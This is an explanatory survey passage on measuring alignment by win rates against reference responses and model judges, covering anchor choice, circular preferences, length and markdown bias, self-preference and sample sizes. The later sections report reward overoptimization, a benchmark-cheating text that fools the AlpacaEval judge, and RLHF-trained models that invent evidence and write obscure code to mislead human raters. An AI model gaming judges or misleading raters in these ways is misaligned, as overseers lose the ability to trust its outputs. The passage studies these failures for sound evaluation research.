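The rejected response is the easiest opponent in the dataset. Even the original model would beat it 58% of the time if three quarters of the labels were right, so a win rate just above 50% against it is poor. Rejected responses are more useful for checking the judge. If the judge compares them with the chosen responses, the win rate of the chosen responses measures how often the judge agrees with the dataset's labels.

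A 50% win rate against the starting model means no improvement, apart from noise and bias in the judge. Bai and colleagues reported their main results as the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred a model to the 52-billion-parameter one they had started from. *Safe RLHF* (2023) also compares against the starting model, Alpaca-7B, but reports separate win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separate rates show whether a model has gained on one at the expense of the other. Raters also agreed more often on the separate questions (69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

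The drawback is that every paper has its own starting model. A win rate of 80% over a model that often repeats its instructions may be a smaller achievement than 55% over a good one, and readers can't compare the two figures.

Answers by skilled people seem harder to beat. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write conversations with a high-quality assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers advised caution because the test was not adversarial and may not represent real-world tasks.

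Human-written answers are an easy opponent when language models are the judges. Lyu and colleagues had four judges, two versions of GPT-4 and two of Llama 3.1, compare models' answers with ones that people had written for the same instructions. All four strongly preferred the models' answers. Lyu and colleagues think the judges favor the style of machine-written text and overlook qualities such as correctness. This is plausible, but they did not ask people to make the same comparison, so the human-written answers may have been worse in some cases. A win rate against human-written text therefore needs a check by human raters before anyone takes it as evidence that a model writes better than people.

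### One opponent for many models

To rank many models, researchers often choose one as an anchor and compare all the others with it. With 22 models, this means comparing 21 pairs instead of all 231.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how well comparing models with a single opponent, called the anchor, reproduces the ranking from comparing every pair. They had five language models judge every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, about 866,000 comparisons in total, and computed a full ranking for each judge. Then they used each of the 22 models as the anchor in turn and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the full one.

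Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, with a tau of 0.957, or about 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of 0.818, or about 21 pairs in the wrong order. The second-worst was Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models. Anchors from the middle of the ranking generally gave better results than those at either end.

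With a very strong or very weak anchor, nearly every model gets the same verdict. o3 beat all the other models on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so when o3 is the anchor, those prompts don't show how the others compare. Suppose 21 models face an anchor on one prompt, with no ties. If 10 of them beat it, the two models get different verdicts in 110 of the 210 possible pairs. If only one beats it, that number falls to 20, and if none do, it falls to zero.

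Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a sample informative for two models if their verdicts against the anchor differ. They count clear and slight wins as different verdicts, and likewise clear and slight losses. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of samples were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. At least 39% of the judging was therefore wasted, and they conclude that even 750 prompts are too few to separate close competitors reliably.

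The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Changing the anchor moved tau, which measures agreement with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, by between 0.18 and 0.31, depending on the judge. Changing the judge moved it by 0.18 when all pairs were compared. Papers often justify their choice of judge at length but simply take the opponent from an existing benchmark.

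Lyu and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they say that changing the opponent from Llama-3.1-405B to GPT-4 Turbo did not affect their setup. But they tested how often judges agreed with people, not whether the models' ranking stayed the same, and both opponents were strong.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding anchors where possible. If a paper proposes a new training method, the natural opponent is the method it is meant to improve on. With up to three models, comparing all pairs requires no more comparisons than using an outside anchor. An outside anchor is needed only for a full ranking of four or more models, and it should be close to them in ability. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors, so researchers can check a candidate with little effort. A set of chosen responses is also a kind of anchor, and it is a bad one if every model in a comparison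 beats it nine times out of ten.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Using one opponent to rank other models also assumes that preferences are transitive, which means that if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. A sensible judge can break this rule. Suppose it prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and three models rank as follows on those qualities.

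| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Three models can beat one another in a circle. On a given prompt, model A may beat B on accuracy and completeness, B may beat C on accuracy and brevity, and C may beat A on completeness and brevity. If this pattern is slightly more common than its reverse, each model might win 55% of its comparisons with the next one in the circle. Against C, B then scores 55% and A scores 45%, so B looks better than A, even though A beats B in a direct comparison. Any of the three models can come first, depending on the opponent.

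*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts on three models broke transitivity on 4% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% regardless of how close the models were. A judge that tossed a coin would break transitivity 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was hardly better than chance in this respect. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three verdicts changed with the order of the answers.

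Position bias explains only part of the problem, because GPT-4 Turbo also produced some circular preferences on prompts where the order of the answers made no difference. Both allowing ties and having it reason step by step made circles more common. Newer judges produce them too, and for long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that circles are very common among nearly equal alternatives, so a circle does not prove that a judge is bad.

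Most of this averages out over many prompts. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and judged each pair in both orders, they found no case in which A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. They did find milder inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were exactly even, so they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of its comparisons and GPT-4o won 68%. GPT-4 Turbo ranked above GPT-4o when Claude was the opponent, but just below it when the opponent was Llama-3-70B.

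Only 20% of the models kept the same rank no matter which of the 20 was the opponent. Xu and colleagues blame non-transitivity, but chance must also have contributed, because many models were within a point or two of each other and would have changed places if the test were repeated. They propose a round-robin, in which every model plays every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings. After an adjustment for answer length, this raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86. Matching each new model with only a few opponents of similar strength takes fewer comparisons and does nearly as well.

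Comparing two models through a shared opponent can work well when their scores clearly differ. DPO won 61% of comparisons against the Reddit posters and PPO won 57%. Under Bradley–Terry, these rates imply that DPO would win 54% of direct comparisons with PPO, and it did when judged with the same GPT-4 prompt. A direct comparison is still safer for deciding which of two models is better.

### The reference as a guide for the judge

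Researchers can use a reference response as an example rather than an opponent, showing it to the judge as a good answer while the judge compares two other responses. Lyu and colleagues did this with the same human-written answers that their judges had rated poorly. Agreement with human annotators rose from 66.2% to 67.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4, but fell for the smallest judge.

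Shi and colleagues found that a reference helps a judge model more when the prompt explains in detail how to use it. They tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets with human labels, with references mostly written by GPT-4o. With a standard prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with the human labels 72.3% of the time. Adding a reference with little guidance raised agreement to about 74% or 75%. Agreement reached 79.1% when the prompt gave detailed instructions to check facts against the reference and compare how well each answer matched it.

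Weaker judges gained the most, with Llama-3-8B rising from 60.1% to 77.5% and Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Part of the gain came from better instructions rather than the reference, since Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference already brought Llama-3-8B to 72.3%. One judge, Qwen-2.5-14B, did slightly better with that prompt than with the reference.

A model can beat a reference used as an opponent by writing something better in a completely different way, but when the reference is a guide, an answer gains by resembling it. Shi and colleagues instruct the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which could penalize an answer that improves on it, much as ROUGE does.

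HREF contains a possible example. It scores open questions by which answer is closer in meaning to a human-written one, as measured by a program. On these questions dolly-v2-12b, a weak model from 2023, scored 75.5% against Llama-3.1-405B, but it scored zero on summaries, where a language model was the judge. Brevity may partly explain this, and people may have agreed with some of the verdicts in dolly's favor. On open questions, picking the shorter answer matched human preferences 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than the similarity measure did.

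A known answer can therefore serve as an opponent even if it isn't good, but a guide has to be good. HH's chosen responses would make poor guides, because the chosen response is the worse of the two answers in perhaps a quarter of the pairs.

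## What can raise a win rate without making the model better aligned?

A win rate rises whenever the judge prefers the new answers, for whatever reason. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions once normally, once with a request for as much detail as possible, and once with a request to be concise. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the answers. Against the normal answers, the detailed ones won 64.3% of the time and the concise ones 22.9%, although the same model wrote all of them.

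### Why preference training makes answers longer

Chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH, and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. Yet after they trained Pythia-2.8B on these datasets with DPO, its answers were on average about twice as long as either the chosen or the rejected responses. The weaker the penalty against drift from the starting model, the longer the answers became.

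DPO has no separate reward model, but its formula gives every response a score. Park and colleagues found little or no link between this score and length on the dataset's own responses. On the trained model's answers, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score. The dataset has few responses as long as the model's answers, so its labels could not correct the score's dependence on length.

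Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, point to the formula itself as another cause. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer responses contribute more terms. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02. The log-probability of a chosen response of 100 tokens then rises by 2, and that of a rejected response of 50 tokens rises by 1. The formula counts the difference as a learned preference, although the two responses gained equally per token. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore learns too much from long chosen responses and too little from short, sound ones.

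They tested this on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with ratings by GPT-4. They took 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was the longer one and another 27,000 in which it was the shorter one. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0% on five standard tests of skills such as arithmetic and following instructions when trained on the first set, and 40.6% when trained on the second. The researchers then changed the formula to use an equal number of randomly sampled tokens from each response, a method they call SamPO. With this change, the averages were 50.8% and 49.7%.

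Park and colleagues instead subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token, so training gives more weight to pairs with a short chosen response and less to pairs with a long one.

### How much of the gain on HH and TL;DR is length?

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the chosen responses. When they added a penalty for length and kept the drift penalty unchanged, answers became much shorter, but the win rate rose only slightly on HH and fell only slightly on TL;DR. Neither change was statistically significant. The extra length of ordinary DPO answers therefore seems to have added few wins.

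They also compared models whose answers were equally long. Ordinary DPO keeps its answers short only under a strong drift penalty, and at that length the models trained with a length penalty did better by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. These gaps show that a strong drift penalty also suppresses improvements unrelated to length. They don't measure how much of DPO's gain came from length.

On HH, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. Further training made the answers longer without raising the win rate. The model trained with a length penalty improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers about half as long.

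Lu and colleagues compared nine training methods on the same two datasets, measuring win rates against the starting model. The table shows five of the methods. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them.

| Method | HH win rate | HH tokens | TL;DR win rate | TL;DR tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
| DPO with a charge for length | 69.0% | 246 | 58.1% | 47 |
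| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |
| DPO plus imitation of chosen responses | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% | 41 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 | 33.3% | 32 |

On TL;DR, the four methods with the shortest summaries had the four lowest win rates, as one would expect if GPT-4 favours length, but on HH the four methods with the shortest answers had the four highest. Some of those HH answers had little content. For example, SimPO's model wrote only "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred response was "I'll give you the links". Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 preferred such answers because it had to pick a winner. A short answer can also win without being helpful, and researchers can't assume that a length bias always runs in the same direction.

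### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues correct for length after the judging. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on each model:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(*m* + φ × tanh(*D*/*s*) + *i*)

Here logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), *m* is the model's advantage over its opponent, *D* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The function tanh levels off at 1, so an answer that is already far longer gains little from extra length. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model, and *i* accounts for how hard each instruction is. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions when *D* is set to zero.

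Suppose, ignoring the instruction term, that a model's answers are 500 characters longer than the opponent's on 80 prompts and 500 shorter on 20. The standard deviation of the length differences is 400, and tanh(500/400) is about 0.85. If the model wins 61% of the first group and 22% of the second, its raw win rate is 53%. The regression fits these results with *m* = −0.4 and φ = 1. At equal length, the predicted win rate is 1/(1 + e^0.4), or 40%, which puts the model clearly behind its opponent instead of slightly ahead.

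Real corrections for length can be just as large. In March 2024, a small Mistral model trained with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9% on AlpacaEval, using the best of 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4's June 2023 version had 15.8%, with answers less than half as long. After the correction, the two were nearly level, at 30.0% and 30.2%. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

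Someone can exploit the regression itself by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving intact only the good ones that are about as long as the opponent's. The regression then attributes the losses to the answers' shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Restraining the size of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

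In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that GPT-4 Turbo gave under different instructions. They also built AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark in which GPT-4 wrote the opponents' answers in five length bands, so that each answer is compared with one of similar length. The table shows win rates on both versions.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | People | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, matched lengths |
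|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable, because the raw rate is closer to the human one in every row. But the human rates in the first column also reflect the difference in length, which length control is meant to remove. The last column is a fairer comparison, and against it the length-controlled rates are off by 6, 2 and 10 points instead of 24, 7 and 17. The 10-point error is still serious. Longer answers usually contain more useful content, so the regression may remove credit for that content along with credit for length. Matching lengths avoids the regression, and GPT-4's rates on AdapAlpaca were within about a point of the human ones. However, an answer written to fill a length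 band may be better or worse than one of natural length.

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to estimate how much of DPO's gain came from length, testing the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 6.5 at 13 billion and 8.3 at 70 billion. Against answers of matched length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. By this estimate, length accounted for about a third of the gain for the smallest model and a sixth for the largest.

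### Length bias in newer judges

Answer length still affects published comparisons of training methods. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports that most of the methods it tested raised a small model's AlpacaEval win rate, but many lowered the length-controlled rate. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a new method with DPO at 16 settings. The new method had the higher length-controlled rate at 13 settings and the higher raw rate at 9, so it looks clearly better on the first measure but about the same on the second.

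The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers conflicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. With that many pairs, chance typically produces correlations of around 0.02, so 21 values so close to zero may mean the measure was insensitive. A correlation across natural answers also combines length bias with real differences in quality, and the two could cancel each other out.

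*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) controlled the content instead. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. In other pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other used plain prose. The table gives the net win rates of the longer answer and of the markdown answer.

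| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | +76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | +72 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | +68 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | +40 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | +10 points |

Norman and colleagues included all five models among the 21 they tested, so the conflict comes from the method, not the choice of judges. Soumik's test is more direct, although 50 pairs leave a wide margin of error. It suggests that length bias persists in some judges and has disappeared or reversed in others. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

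The length bias of reward models has also changed direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models on school maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. One model, based on the older DeBERTa network, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of these, built on Llama, picked it 56% of the time when it was wordy and 81% when it was concise.

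Judges are sometimes right to prefer the longer answer. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-examines a surprising AlpacaEval result in which Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Next-80B gave longer answers, but it still won with all three judges after two different corrections for length.

### Formatting

Four of Soumik's five judges had a large bias towards markdown, and for all of them except Llama it was stronger than the bias towards length. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. The four biased judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, which is close to the human rate.

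A judge with this bias could inflate a recent model's win rate on HH, where the chosen responses are mostly plain prose. Removing the formatting from both answers before judging would prevent this, though it would also hide cases where a table or a list helps. Researchers can instead add a formatting term to the length regression, as Dubois and colleagues suggest.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

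A confident, well-organized wrong answer can win if the judge can't tell it's wrong. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 corrected maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked the answers as right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

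The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Right itself, no reference | Wrong itself, no reference | Wrong itself, own answer as reference | Wrong itself, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
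| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Questions that a judge gets wrong are probably harder to grade, but this can't explain the whole drop, because an expert's reference restored most of the agreement on the same questions. Whether the reference is correct matters more than who wrote it. When the judges graded answers one at a time on questions GPT-4o could answer, GPT-4o's checked answers worked nearly as well as the experts' (0.61 against 0.69). A subtly wrong reference was worse than none (0.21 against 0.46). Krumdick and colleagues found such errors in MT-Bench, where 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers to the maths and reasoning questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

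Newer judges can answer more questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove its cause. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench's human preferences, the same judges had kappas of 0.45, 0.46 and 0.49. Judges have become much better at recognizing correct answers, but hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer.

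### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge is especially likely to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, which is most likely when the answer is its own. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiments, judges marked their own wrong answers as correct more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference, and it was smaller when an expert wrote the reference.

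The effect on win rates can be hard to isolate. Dubois and colleagues repeated part of their ranking with three judges, using GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent each time. The table shows the length-controlled win rates.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's win rate | Mistral Large's win rate | GPT-4's win rate (June 2023 version) | GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
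| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it. But it also scored the other three models an average of 7 points higher, so only about 6 points look like self-preference. The general difference may arise because GPT-4 Turbo favoured its own answers, which were in every comparison it judged. Even so, the three judges put GPT-4 Turbo, Claude and Mistral in the same order, and neither Claude nor Mistral ranked itself first. Soumik's newer tests also found that a judge doesn't always favour its own family.

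A judge and a model can also be related through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on text from larger ones and used the larger ones as judges. The judges tended to favour the models trained on their own text. Preference labels can have a similar effect. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences with one trained on a simple rule that prefers the larger model's response. The first model's answers were about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o's labels favoured length. A judge with the same bias would favour the longer answers. Using a judge from another developer removes the direct relationship, but not the biases that many models share.

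### Optimizing against the judge

Training can also increase a flaw in the labels until answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with one reward model standing in for people and others trained on its labels. They measured how the first model's score changed as they optimized against the others. For reinforcement learning, the relationship was

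*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *R* is the gain in the true score, *a* and *b* are constants, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output has moved from the starting model's. The gain peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in win rates as models moved further from the starting model. They trained models of three sizes on TL;DR with DPO and two related methods, at seven strengths of drift penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's summaries. With a weak penalty, the win rate was often highest after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to get worse almost immediately.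 Penalizing length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse, so length was not the only thing the models exploited.

The win rate judged by GPT-4 could reveal this decline because people, not GPT-4, had labelled the training data. If the same judge provides the labels, picks the best checkpoint or chooses among candidate answers, the win rate can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers can guard against this by reserving one judge for the final comparison and by testing skills that the judge does not score.

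A released SimPO version of Llama-3-8B shows why the second check matters. When Lu and colleagues tested it, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 43.4%, compared with 22.9% for the model it started from. But its scores fell by 2 to 3 points on tests of arithmetic, following instructions, physical common sense and general knowledge, and rose only on a fifth test, which measured truthfulness.

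In the extreme case, answers can get a high win rate without responding to the prompts at all. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text as the answer to every AlpacaEval instruction and got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The text imitated the structure of the judge's prompt, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. No honest training method would produce such a text, but the result shows that a high win rate from a language-model judge doesn't guarantee even that the answers are relevant. A person could discover the problem by reading a few of the answers.

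### Training that persuades people

Human raters can be misled in ways that are harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model more correct or only more convincing. The paper used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program.

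They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions per task, written by the model before and after training. The raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which model had written each answer. The table shows the effect of training.

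| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The trained reading models cherry-picked or invented evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One supported its choice with made-up statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater accepted them as proof. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so raters had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. One program passed every test its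 rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the rater's first test.

The flawed reward seems to be the main cause of these results, because models trained on actual correctness became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Careless rating does not explain the results, since raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them.

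Wen and colleagues had people approve or reject single outputs rather than compare pairs, and their models were small. The effect on a win rate could differ, especially for short texts. A rater can check a TL;DR summary against a Reddit post in a minute or two, but can't easily check an HH answer about medicine or law.

The finding also limits what human agreement can show about GPT-4. Researchers usually validate GPT-4 as a judge by checking that its verdicts or win rates match those of people. If GPT-4 had always agreed with the raters in the first row, it would have passed this check perfectly while approving 65% of the wrong answers in the comparison. An agreement rate measured before training may also not hold afterwards, since training can change how often people are fooled. For claims that a rater can't check quickly, GPT-4's verdicts need to be compared with known answers or with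 the verdicts of experts who have enough time.

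## How many comparisons are needed, and can a judge's errors be corrected?

A win rate measured on 100 prompts would differ on another 100, and it is also affected by the judge's mistakes. More comparisons reduce the sampling error but not the judge's bias. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge's errors raise one model's win rate to 52%. On 100 comparisons the margin of error is about 10 points, so the lead is too small to distinguish from chance. On 10,000 comparisons the margin is 1 point, so the judge's bias looks like a real difference between the models.

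### The margin of error

If *w* and *l* are the shares of wins and losses in *n* independent comparisons, the variance of the half-tie score is

(*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²) / (4*n*)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. In about 95% of such tests, the true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score. This range is called a 95% confidence interval.

Yuan and colleagues' model had 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses against the chosen responses, a half-tie score of 74%. With *n* = 100, the standard error is 3.4 points and the 95% interval runs from 67% to 81%. If the comparison used only 25 pairs, as their appendix suggests, the margin of error grows from about 7 points to 13. Against the PPO model (27 wins, 48 ties, 25 losses), the score is 51% and the interval is 44% to 58%, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

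Ties narrow the interval because a tie always counts as half a win. With no ties, a score of 50% on 100 comparisons has a margin of error of 10 percentage points, versus 7 for the PPO comparison.

The comparisons have to be independent, so *n* is the number of different pairs, not the number of verdicts. Rafailov and colleagues used 150 pairs, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 54% of the time. The margin of error is 8 points, so that result alone can't establish that DPO was ahead.

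The formula also fails near 0% and 100%. If a model wins all 20 of its comparisons, the formula gives a margin of zero, although 20 wins can't show that the model never loses. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for results without ties, gives 84% to 100%. After testing many methods in simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends it for single win-or-lose rates on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo warns against the popular bootstrap, which estimates the margin by resampling the data many times, because its intervals were nearly always too narrow on fewer than 100 items. Many papers give no margin at all. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

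A sign test checks whether a lead could be luck. It drops the ties and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining comparisons at least as unevenly. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. The p-value is far below one in a million for 59 wins and 11 losses, and 89% for 27 wins and 25 losses.

### Was PRO's lead larger than chance?

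Song and colleagues claim that both GPT-4 and people significantly favoured their PRO model. A sign test can check this, assuming 20 pairs from each of the four parts of HH, as the percentages suggest. If there were 40 pairs per part, every count in the human evaluation would have to be even by coincidence. Three annotators took part, so the published figures are probably majority verdicts, or else the annotators divided the pairs.

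On this reading, the human verdicts are 18 wins and 17 losses, the most even split that 35 pairs allow, so the p-value is 100%. A significant lead would have needed at least 24 wins to 11 losses. The half-tie score is 51%, with an interval from 43% to 58%. The human ratings therefore show neither that PRO was better than the chosen responses nor that it was equally good.

GPT-4's half-tie score for PRO was 57%. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, but *n* is still 80, so the interval runs from about 47% to 68% and this lead is also within the range of chance. The calculation assumes that GPT-4 usually gave the same verdict in both orders. If its verdict flipped on around half of the pairs or more, the scores would vary less and the lead could be significant, but the order of the answers would then have decided many of the verdicts.

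Only the base part of HH's helpful data shows a lead that might be more than luck. GPT-4 preferred PRO there on the equivalent of 15.5 pairs out of 20. The p-value is about 4% for 15 wins and 1% for 16. However, this was the most lopsided of four results, so it was more likely to look significant by chance than a single result would be.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many comparisons a sign test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of a given size. The last two columns allow for comparisons that can't separate the models, at the rates the researchers measured for their most and least informative anchors.

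| True decisive win rate | Decisive comparisons needed | Total if 39% are uninformative | Total if 55% are uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. These figures are minimums because they come from a one-sided test, which only checks for a lead in the direction the researchers expect. Testing for a difference in either direction would take about 780 comparisons instead of 617.

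When a model's answers are compared directly with the chosen responses, ties are the uninformative comparisons. In the PRO study, people judged 56% of the pairs to be ties. At that rate, detecting a true win rate of 55% among the pairs that aren't ties takes about 1,400 pairs in total, more than 17 times as many as the study seems to have used.

Somewhat fewer comparisons can be enough if the judge grades how clear each win or loss is, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a clear win more weight than a slight one. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues where 54% of comparisons were informative, this test needed 930 comparisons to detect a 55% rate, while the sign test needed 1,143. However, the Wilcoxon test relies on stronger assumptions about the data than the sign test does.

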